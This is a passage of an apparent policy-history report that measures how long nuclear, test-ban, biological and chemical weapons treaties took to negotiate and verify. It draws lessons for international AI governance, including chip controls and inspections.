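| Counting from | IAEA Statute: years to signature | Years to entry into force | Non-Proliferation Treaty: years to signature | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-power declaration, 15 November 1945 | 10.9 | 11.7 | 22.6 | 24.3 |
| "Atoms for Peace" speech, 8 December 1953 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 16.2 |
| Irish resolution, 4 December 1961 | – | – | 6.6 | 8.2 |

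The main figure for this case is 22.6 years, from the declaration of 1945 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the first worldwide treaty to restrict who may have nuclear weapons. Counting to the IAEA Statute instead would cut it by more than half. Eisenhower's speech cannot be a starting text under the counting rule used here, because it was one government's proposal. The Irish resolution could be one, but it dealt with a much narrower question than the declaration and came after 16 years in which states had learned what they could not agree on. Counting from the resolution gives 6.6 years, which fairly measures how long states needed once they had settled for stopping the spread of the bomb, but leaves out the years before they narrowed their aim.

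Even 22.6 years is generous if the test is the original demand. A treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright opened for signature in September 2017, nearly 72 years after the declaration, and no state that has such weapons has joined it. (Agreements to stop testing them followed a separate course.)

### The comparison with AI

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Many discuss an international inspectorate modelled on the IAEA. Others note that bombs need scarce materials, which inspectors can count, and suggest that governments control the advanced chips used to train AI in a similar way. A few revive the 1946 idea of an international body with direct control over the technology.

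The comparison with AI is open to serious objections. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI has uses across the whole economy, and private companies do most of the development. Software is easy to copy and hard to detect. Even chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive, and controls on them do little once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Zaidi and Dafoe add that nuclear weapons bring little further advantage once a country can retaliate after any attack, but they see no obvious point at which the advantage from AI would level off. If that is right, the leading AI powers have less reason to accept limits than the superpowers had in 1967.

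Governments were alarmed by the bomb after Hiroshima, and in January 1946 they created a commission without a single opposing vote, but its negotiations had failed by the end of the year. This failure weakens the contrast that critics also draw with AI, that governments do not agree on its dangers as they did on those of the bomb.

Hatz accepts most of the differences but argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because failures also offer lessons. Those lessons are open to dispute. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. But Zaidi and Dafoe think Stalin would probably have refused every form of control. If so, a fairer plan would also have failed, and the episode is poor evidence about how much fairness matters.

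Researchers are similarly divided on verification. Wasil and colleagues compared five international security arrangements, including the IAEA, and concluded that an AI agreement will probably need effective verification as a foundation. Baker, one of the more optimistic writers in Hatz's review, thinks verification may be manageable if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods early. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial exception, since states signed it in 1968 and worked out most of the inspections afterwards. They could do so partly because the IAEA had already been inspecting nuclear plants for several years.

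Zaidi and Dafoe advise against drawing strong conclusions from how the 1946 talks ended, because they were a single case and one large shock could have changed the result. They mention one historian's suggestion that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

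## The nuclear test ban, 1954 to 2026

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Castle Bravo test. The explosion was more than twice as powerful as its designers had expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. Several of the boat's crew became seriously ill and one died. A few weeks later India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear tests. The first treaty to restrict tests opened for signature nine years after his appeal. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature 42 years after the appeal and has still not entered into force.

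### Where the clock starts

The count for this case starts on 31 October 1958, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban at a conference in Geneva, because there was no earlier joint declaration to count from. Nehru's call and the Soviet proposal for a test ban in May 1955 each came from a single government. The closest thing to a joint starting text is a report that scientists from East and West agreed on in August 1958, but it dealt with how to detect explosions and contained no demands. All three states stopped testing at about the time the conference opened, under a moratorium that, like a declaration, was a public commitment but not legally binding.

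| Counting from | Partial ban: years to signature | Years to entry into force | Full ban: years to signature | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nehru's call, 2 April 1954 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 42.5 | Not in force |
| Geneva conference, 31 October 1958 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 37.9 | Not in force |
| Signature of the partial ban, 5 August 1963 | – | – | 33.1 | Not in force |
| Start of talks on the 1996 treaty, January 1994 | – | – | 2.7 | Not in force |

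The main figure for this case is 4.8 years, because the partial ban was the first treaty to limit testing. But the three governments had gone to Geneva to discuss a ban on all tests, and the figure for that goal is 37.9 years.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

The Soviet government wanted to stop testing before setting up controls, while the United States wanted the controls first. They had also disagreed about this order in 1946, over the Baruch Plan. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that technical experts meet before any political decision. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a test ban was a political matter, but soon agreed to the meeting. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August.

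*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains the problem the experts faced. A nuclear explosion in the air or the sea produces pressure waves that distant instruments can detect, and one in the air also scatters radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion may release no debris. In that case, the only distant sign of it is seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

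The experts accepted one way to tell explosions from earthquakes, based on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. But when the event is weak, this small first movement is easily lost in the Earth's background vibration.

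The conference recommended about 170 control posts on land and ten ships. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the experts expected this network to detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) A CIA account of the conference says that identifying a one-kiloton underground explosion would have required unusually favourable conditions. The experts estimated that each year between 20 and 100 earthquakes on land would look the same as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of such events, but the report left open who would send them. The Western delegates wanted every unidentified event inspected, while the Soviet delegates wanted each country to have a veto.

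All this rested on very little evidence, because there had been only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion before the conference, a 1.7-kiloton American test in Nevada in September 1957. The Americans carried out several more in October 1958, and in January their chief delegate told his Soviet counterpart that the proposed network would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then testified to Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China alone would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s seismologists put the number of such earthquakes at approximately zero.

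The American physicist Albert Latter raised another difficulty when he calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. A government panel thought a tenfold reduction more likely. Hans Bethe, who presented the theory with Latter, recalled that "the Russians seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole." Soviet delegates asked why a country that was serious about a ban would spend money on ways to evade it.

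Scientists could estimate how many small tests might escape detection, but better data could not have settled the argument completely because governments still had to decide how many they would tolerate. Richards and Zavales think officials repeatedly asked technical experts to answer this political question.

### Twenty inspections or three

By early 1960 the two sides were closer to agreement. In February the United States proposed to ban all tests except underground ones below a seismic magnitude of 4.75, which its experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold, provided that nobody tested below it for the time being. Burr and Montford say that a summit in Paris in May still had to settle how long this further moratorium on smaller tests would last and how many inspections each country would accept. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American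 U-2 spy plane over Soviet territory, which ended the chance of an agreement at the summit.

The bargaining over inspections went on for another three years.

| Date | Yearly inspections in the Soviet Union: American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | About 20 | No figure |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than 12 to 20 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
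| April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| After August 1963 | 7 | None |

The American figure fell partly because new seismic data showed that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, rather than the 100 estimated earlier. Inspectors would therefore have fewer suspicious events to check. Burr and Montford found that Kennedy, who had succeeded Eisenhower in 1961, was willing to consider six inspections or even five.

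The two governments were only two or three inspections apart, but each also cared about inspection for other reasons. Eisenhower had seen it as a way to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev later wrote that foreign inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." The two sides also had not agreed on how an inspection would work. Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate, and Richards and Zavales doubt that enough senators would have supported a full ban even if he and Khrushchev had settled on a number.

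The voluntary moratorium had meanwhile collapsed after just under three years. France, which had never joined it, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union began a series of tests that it had evidently been preparing for some time. One of them, on 30 October, remains the largest man-made explosion. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks of the first Soviet test and atmospheric testing the following April.

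### Cuba, a speech and ten days in Moscow

Western leaders had proposed a test ban that exempted underground tests before 1963. Eisenhower suggested one in 1959, and the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* describes a similar offer by Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in September 1961. In August 1962 the United States and Britain submitted two draft treaties in Geneva. One banned all tests and required inspections, while the other, which was much shorter, exempted underground tests and required no inspections. The Soviet Union rejected both.

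Two months later the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. The crisis seems to have made both leaders want some agreement more, without bringing them much closer on the one they were discussing. Both histories of the treaty support the usual view that the fright made each side more willing to compromise, but the timing fits only in part. Khrushchev renewed his offer of two or three inspections in December 1962, yet according to an IAEA account, talks resumed in January and promptly deadlocked on the same issue.

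Senator J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, suggested another reason for the Soviet change of mind. He called the Cuban crisis a "sobering glimpse" of nuclear war, but also thought the tests of 1961 and 1962 had convinced Soviet scientists that they had roughly caught up with the United States in many critical areas. He admitted that this was speculation. If he was right, the testing that ended the moratorium also made a ban easier for the Soviet government to accept.

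New American strategic plans also put less weight on very large warheads, which were the main reason to test in the atmosphere. Fallout had risen sharply after the tests of 1961 and 1962, and some scientists warned of radioactive iodine in milk. At the end of May 1963, thirty-four senators proposed a resolution in favour of a partial ban.

On 10 June, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy called for easing the Cold War and making a new effort on the test ban. Khrushchev described it as the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt." On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the first time he did not also insist on a moratorium on underground tests.

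Negotiators from the three governments met in Moscow on 15 July. The Americans again sought a full ban and asked for their seismologist to meet his Soviet colleagues, but the Soviets replied that they were all away from Moscow or otherwise unavailable. After a few days the delegates turned to the Western draft of August 1962, and on 25 July, ten days after the talks began, they initialled an almost identical text. The foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August, the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October.

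The talks were short because the text had existed for eleven months. The Soviet government was now willing to leave out underground tests, so inspections were no longer in dispute. The treaty contains no verification measures because each power trusted its own instruments to detect a test in the air, the sea or space.

Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, which was close to testing its own bomb. The Office of the Historian quotes an American assessment that he wanted as many countries as possible to join, so that China would be alone in refusing. Kennedy hoped the treaty would put pressure on the Chinese programme. Over a hundred countries had signed by the end of the year, but China and France did not join. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

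### Did the partial ban delay the full one?

In the preamble to the 1963 treaty, the three powers promised to go on negotiating until they had ended all nuclear tests, but they did not have a text for another 33 years. Critics of the partial ban argue that it removed the pressure to go further, because most people had objected to the fallout, and underground tests, which the treaty still allowed, produced very little of it.

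The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the Partial Test Ban Treaty in the Senate on several conditions, including an extensive programme of underground testing, and Kennedy accepted them. *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (1968), the agency's own secret history, records that the Soviet Union withdrew its offer of two or three inspections once the treaty was signed. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Burr and Montford call the treaty a success for public health, but conclude that it helped the superpowers develop weapons because it made underground testing routine.

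But this argument holds only if a full ban was within reach in 1963, and it probably wasn't. The two sides disagreed on inspections, the Senate was doubtful and the Joint Chiefs were opposed. Officials also kept working on a full ban afterwards. In July 1965 the ACDA circulated several new proposals in Washington, and estimated that better instruments now made three inspections a year as effective as seven would have been in 1963. The secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, was broadly in favour. The remaining objections all predated the partial ban. The Joint Chiefs replied that the Soviet Union could still test small weapons in secret and change the military balance, and the Soviet government had refused technical talks that spring, saying the obstacles were political.

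The loss of public pressure may have mattered more a few years later. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963, even though nobody had built the network of control posts. Verification is therefore a weak explanation for the delay after that point. Both superpowers still wanted new warheads, and few voters worried about explosions under the Nevada desert. Continued fallout might have made testing harder to defend, but nobody can know whether it would have led to a full ban, since the alarm of 1954 to 1963 had produced only a partial one.

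In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. From 1977 to 1980 they and Britain discussed a full ban but did not agree on one. After the Cold War, the two superpowers had less need for new warheads. The United States carried out its last test in 1992. In late 1993 the UN General Assembly unanimously asked the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, to draft a treaty, and talks began in January 1994.

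*30 years later* (2026), an article by IPPNW, an international physicians' campaign against nuclear weapons, dates serious progress from 1995, when a conference of the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty made the treaty permanent. Countries without nuclear weapons had asked for a test ban in return, and the conference set 1996 as the deadline. China and France announced that they needed a few more tests before a ban.

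### Forty-four ratifications

The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so India could block the text in August 1996. It objected that the nuclear powers had not committed to disarm by a fixed date. Other states then took the treaty to the General Assembly, which needed only a majority and adopted it on 10 September. President Bill Clinton signed it on 24 September with the pen Kennedy had used in 1963, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

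States adopted the treaty by outvoting India, but it cannot enter into force until India ratifies it. It takes effect 180 days after ratification by all 44 states listed in an annex, including India. These states had nuclear power or research reactors at the time and took part in the final negotiations. Britain, China and Russia had wanted such a clause so that they would not be bound before India, Israel and Pakistan were. The partial ban had needed ratification only by the three states that drafted it, and it entered into force 66 days after they signed it.

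Nine of the 44 are still missing:

| Position in December 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Signed and ratified, then withdrew ratification | Russia |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

The US Senate voted against the treaty in October 1999, by 51 to 48. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying that it wanted to match the American position, though it remains a signatory. Support elsewhere is nearly universal. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that, with Tonga's ratification, every state in the Pacific region has now ratified. Zakharova (2026), in *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям*, counts 179 ratifications among 188 signatories. Even so, the entry-into-force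 clause allows any one of the nine states whose ratification is still required to keep the treaty out of force indefinitely.

The treaty has still had considerable influence. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and North Korea did so six times between 2006 and 2017, but no state has announced a nuclear explosion since. A preparatory commission in Vienna already runs the treaty's worldwide monitoring system, which the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes as more effective than the negotiators had envisaged.

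### The position on testing in 2025 and 2026

On 29 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" because other countries were testing. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons. Listeners disagreed about whether he meant explosions or missile tests, and later statements by his vice president and secretary of defence did not settle the matter. A week later President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would keep to the treaty but would respond if the United States or another party tested.

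*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Trump had accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. In early 2026 the US government specifically accused China of setting off a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association says that data from the treaty's monitoring system and other seismic networks are inconclusive. With an event that weak, analysts may be unable to tell a nuclear explosion from a conventional one or an earthquake. Experts in 1958 had the same difficulty at five kilotons, so the size below which a test can be disputed has fallen a great deal since then.

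Governments are working outside the treaty to close the remaining gap. The American nuclear weapons agency reported that it had set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada on 30 September to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to mutual visits to nuclear sites.

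The 1996 treaty allows states to demand a short-notice on-site inspection after a suspicious event, but only once the treaty enters into force. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an inspection exercise in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

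## Biological and chemical weapons, 1969 to 2026

On 16 December 1969 the UN General Assembly asked the disarmament conference in Geneva to work urgently on banning chemical and biological weapons. Diplomats had usually treated the two together, but then separated them. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature 2.3 years after the resolution, and the Chemical Weapons Convention 23.1 years after it. Largely the same governments negotiated both treaties in the same forum, so the pair is the closest to a controlled comparison among the eight cases.

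| Counting from | Biological: years to signature | Years to entry into force | Chemical: years to signature | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet statement on disarmament, 20 September 1961 | 10.6 | 13.5 | 31.3 | 35.6 |
| General Assembly resolution, 16 December 1969 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 23.1 | 27.4 |
| Soviet draft on biological weapons alone, 30 March 1971 | 1.0 | 4.0 | – | – |
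| Signature of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10 April 1972 | – | – | 20.8 | 25.1 |

The starting text is the 1969 resolution, although a strict reading of the counting rule could start in 1961, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on eliminating all stocks of both kinds of weapon. *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, a legal history by Tuzmukhamedov, describes this as one item in a plan for general disarmament that came to nothing. Poison gas was not new by 1969, so chemical weapons fit this set of cases less well than biological weapons do.

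### The Geneva Protocol and the British proposal

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. It came out of a League of Nations conference on the arms trade that lasted just over six weeks. The original proposal covered only gas, and Poland suggested adding biological methods. But the Protocol does not forbid states to make or store the weapons, and many governments joined with a reservation that let them retaliate in kind, so for them it was in practice a ban on first use.

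On 6 August 1968 the British minister for disarmament, Fred Mulley, spoke about biological weapons in Geneva and submitted a working paper (CBW Events, *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*). Britain wanted to deal with biological weapons first. Few armies relied on them, but many kept gas to deter an enemy from using it, and would not give it up without good evidence that others had done the same. A single treaty covering both would have to wait until governments found a way to provide that evidence.

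Britain submitted a draft treaty banning biological weapons in July 1969. In September the Soviet Union and its allies submitted a rival draft that covered both biological and chemical weapons, and many non-aligned countries also preferred a single treaty. Opponents of the British plan worried that a separate ban on biological weapons would delay one on chemical weapons, which is largely what happened over the next two decades.

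President Richard Nixon then changed the American position in his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* of 25 November (Nixon, 1969). He renounced biological weapons altogether, limited American research to defence and endorsed the British draft, which until then only Canada had supported. On chemical weapons, he promised only that the United States would never use them first. In a written version, *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), he added that the country would not be open to surprise because its intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes.

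Nixon called the consequences of biological weapons "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable". He was judging their usefulness rather than responding to a technical failure. According to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, the American programme had finally succeeded after 25 years of effort when he ended it. But germs take days to disable anyone, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also fairly cheap, so a nuclear power had little to gain from encouraging other countries to want them. In February 1970 the United States also gave up toxins, which are poisons made by living things, and destroyed its stocks over the next three years.

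The General Assembly adopted its resolution in two parts, three weeks after Nixon's announcement. The first part declared that international law already forbade the use in war of any chemical agent for its toxic effects on people, animals or plants, which included the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. The committee report, the UN General Assembly's *Question of Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1969), shows that the United States, Australia and Portugal voted against this part. The second part, the request to negotiate from which the count starts, asked the Geneva conference to give "urgent consideration" to the measures in both drafts. The United Nations voting record shows 80 votes to 3 for the first part, with 36 abstentions, and 120 to none for the second, with one abstention.

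### The Soviet change of position in 1971

The 1970 talks produced no agreement because the Soviet Union still insisted on one treaty for both biological and chemical weapons. On 30 March 1971 it submitted a draft covering only biological weapons and toxins, with a promise to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, called this a sudden change after two years of Soviet criticism of the British draft.

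Guhin offered an explanation the same day in *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*. He wrote that the Soviet ambassador had hinted such a change would follow once the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol, which it had signed in 1925 but never ratified. Nixon had asked the Senate to approve it, and the Soviet government apparently expected approval soon. That can be only part of the reason, since Moscow moved without waiting for the vote. A government that meant to break a treaty would also risk little by joining one without inspectors, although that does not prove that Soviet leaders already intended to break it.

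The Americans accepted the Soviet draft as the basis for talks. Unlike the British draft, it did not explicitly ban the use of biological weapons. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger) to President Nixon* reported that American officials considered such a ban unnecessary if nobody was allowed to have the weapons. They would ask only for a mention in the preamble.

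On 5 August, about four months after the Soviet change, the United States and a group made up of the Soviet Union and six allies submitted separate drafts. The Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971) notes that the drafts were identical except for the title. The two powers had used the same method for the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967. Britain, which had started the process, refused to sponsor the text, according to a *Financial Times* headline of 6 August. It had wanted an explicit ban on use and a stronger procedure for investigating complaints.

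The General Assembly approved the text on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none. France abstained because the treaty had no verification provisions. The convention opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 10 April 1972.

The Biological Weapons Convention took another three years to enter into force. It needed 22 ratifications, including those of Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, and the American one was late. The Office of the Historian records that the Senate approved neither the Geneva Protocol nor the convention in Nixon's first term. Senators disagreed with the Nixon administration about whether the Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides, and the dispute delayed both treaties. The Senate approved them together in December 1974, and the convention entered into force on 26 March 1975.

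### A treaty without inspectors

Tuzmukhamedov points out that all 15 articles of the Biological Weapons Convention together are barely half as long as one article of the later chemical treaty. Parties to the biological convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. A bacterium that is legal in a vaccine laboratory can therefore be illegal in a weapons plant. A state that suspects another of breaking the convention can consult it or complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

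Neither the British nor the Soviet draft had included routine inspections. Kissinger told Nixon that inspections could work only if they were "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR". He added that biological weapons had "questionable utility", so a complaints procedure would be enough. The United States also had an interest in binding other countries to a policy it had already adopted alone. On this reasoning, it would lose little even if another country cheated.

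The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention. During the 1970s it expanded a secret weapons programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people in it. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

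American officials suspected a violation but could not inspect the plants. *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a Defense Intelligence Agency booklet from the 1980s, correctly accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive programme. It also accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia. Several scientists later disputed the second charge and argued that the supposed toxin, a yellow residue on leaves, was mostly bee droppings. Without inspections, outsiders had trouble telling which accusation was sound.

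From 1989 onwards, defectors revealed the size of the programme. In April 1992 the Russian newspaper *Izvestiya* reported that President Boris Yeltsin had banned work on biological weapons. CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention* lists the headline, which included the words "This Means Work Was Under Way". No state had used the Security Council procedure against the Soviet Union. Russia was the first to use it, in 2022, when it made accusations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. The Council declined to investigate.

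Wasil and colleagues conclude that the lack of verification undermined the convention. But Richard Guthrie, who has reported on its meetings since 2006, argues in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons never spread as widely as many people had feared, and he gives the convention much of the credit. The Soviet programme is strong evidence that a quick treaty without inspections can fail to restrain a major power. However, neither superpower wanted inspectors in its laboratories in 1971, so the likely alternative was no treaty.

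### Chemical weapons after the promise of 1972

Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention committed the parties to negotiate in good faith towards an early agreement on chemical weapons. The Soviet Union and its allies had submitted a draft in Geneva in March 1972, before the convention was signed, and Japan and Britain followed with their own in 1974 and 1976. The Office of the Historian's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* includes a staff proposal for a US-Soviet agreement that Nixon could raise when the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, visited in 1973. The two governments negotiated directly from 1977 to 1980. They came closer to agreeing on what to ban, but not on inspection, and the talks ended after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

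The Soviet Union had roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States nearly 30,000. Both thought their soldiers might face gas in a European war, and neither wanted to destroy its stocks if the other could hide some. Large civilian industries also made many of the ingredients, so negotiators had to find a way to inspect ordinary chemical plants without exposing commercial secrets.

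In April 1984 the American vice-president, George Bush, presented a complete draft treaty in Geneva. It would have let inspectors into certain sites at short notice, and governments could not have refused them. The Soviet government called this a licence to spy. Critics suspected that some officials in Washington had asked for so much because they expected a refusal.

### What changed in the late 1980s

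Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, wanted to reduce the cost and danger of the arms race and was much more willing than his predecessors to allow inspections. In April 1987 he announced that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons. In August his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted short-notice inspections without a right of refusal, and in October the Soviet army showed foreign diplomats its chemical weapons at a base in Shikhany. That December the Soviet Union and the United States signed a treaty on medium-range missiles under which each would inspect the other's bases.

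American officials then worried that inspectors in the United States might see secret military sites that had nothing to do with chemical weapons, and companies worried that inspectors might see their processes. In 1991 the United States and three allies proposed a weaker version, in which the inspected country could limit what the inspectors saw. Britain had tried out ways of doing this in practice inspections at its own military sites.

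Iraq's use of chemical weapons also made a treaty more urgent. UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that chemical weapons had been used against Iranian troops, and in March 1988 Iraqi forces killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with gas in the town of Halabja. Iraq had been a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1931. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris, condemned the use of chemical weapons and called for an early treaty. The danger became more immediate for Western governments during the Gulf War of 1991, when their own troops had to prepare for a gas attack.

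The superpowers had less use for their chemical weapons as the Cold War ended, and in June 1990 they agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. The United States still wanted to keep 2 percent of its stock until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined the treaty, and to retain the right to retaliate with gas. Many other governments objected, and in May 1991 Bush, by then president, gave up both demands.

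Adolf von Wagner, the German diplomat who chaired the final talks, put together a compromise text in 1992. The Geneva conference sent it to the General Assembly in September, and the Assembly approved it without a vote in November. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, and 130 states signed within three days.

### How chemical inspection works

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for a purpose that it forbids. It also lists the chemicals of greatest concern in three schedules, which are used for inspections.

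| Schedule | Chemicals | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons and close ingredients, with almost no civilian use | Sarin, mustard gas | At most one tonne per country, for permitted purposes such as research and protection |
| 2 | Dangerous chemicals with limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas and some inks | Plants declare amounts above low thresholds, and inspectors visit the larger ones |
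| 3 | Dangerous chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors visit some of them |

Each country first declares its weapons, its weapons factories and its relevant civilian plants. Inspectors then watch the weapons being destroyed and check the civilian plants against their declarations by examining records and equipment and sometimes taking samples. This works reasonably well because an army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, and making that much requires raw materials and suitable equipment.

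A government may hide a plant instead of declaring it, so the convention allows any party to demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory. The treaty's executive council can stop an inspection that it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. The inspected country cannot refuse, but under a procedure called managed access it can cover equipment, switch off computers or allow the inspectors into only some rooms. It must then make every reasonable effort to answer their concerns another way. Much of the bargaining after 1987 was about these details. No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because none wanted the embarrassment of a search that found nothing.

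The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997, 180 days after Hungary became the 65th. The US Senate approved it only five days before that date, by 74 votes to 26, and Russia ratified it in November. Because the treaty did not require ratification by any particular state, the United States and Russia, the two largest owners of chemical weapons, could not delay it the way nine states have delayed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

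The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carries out the inspections. Wasil and colleagues note that its founders modelled it on the IAEA and that it has 193 member states. By July 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. After investigators documented this, the other members suspended some of its rights in 2021. Inspection did not stop Syria's violations, but outsiders learned about them within a few years, whereas the Soviet biological programme stayed largely hidden for well over a decade.

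### How close the comparison is

Chemical weapons were more useful to armies than biological weapons seemed to be, and the chemical treaty had an elaborate inspection system. Either difference could explain much of the extra 20 years the chemical treaty took. The comparison cannot fully separate them, since governments demanded inspections partly because the weapons mattered to them. The American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons but keep chemical ones suggests that military value mattered more.

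Most of the 20-year wait for the chemical treaty came while Cold War governments would not accept the inspections they demanded from each other. The treaty was signed about five and a half years after Shevardnadze's announcement in August 1987. The biological treaty had been signed a year after the Soviet Union changed its position. So even when both superpowers had accepted the principle, an agreement with detailed verification took more than five times as long as one without it.

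### The attempt to add verification, 1991 to 2001

After the Cold War, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention tried to give it an inspection system too. In 1991 they asked a group of experts to study possible measures, and in January 1995 they began negotiating a binding protocol.

Biological weapons programs are harder to detect through inspections than chemical ones. A government can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample in days or weeks, so it does not need to store tonnes of material. It can use the same fermenters for vaccines and weapons, and clean them before inspectors arrive. A discrepancy in a plant's records therefore means much less than it would at a chemical factory. The draft protocol relied on declarations from the most relevant laboratories and plants, random visits to them, and investigations of suspected violations.

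In March 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise text of about 210 pages. On 25 July the American delegate, Donald Mahley, rejected it and said changes to the wording would not help. His government argued that the protocol would expose defence research and confidential business information without catching cheats. Wasil and colleagues also cite the concern about proprietary information. American drug companies had the most to lose from visits to their laboratories. Other countries also had objections, notably to Western export controls, but the negotiations stopped after the American decision.

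The American argument had some technical merit, because random visits could easily have missed a small hidden programme. Supporters of the protocol thought even imperfect inspection was better than none, because a government would find cheating harder if it had to explain its laboratories to foreign visitors.

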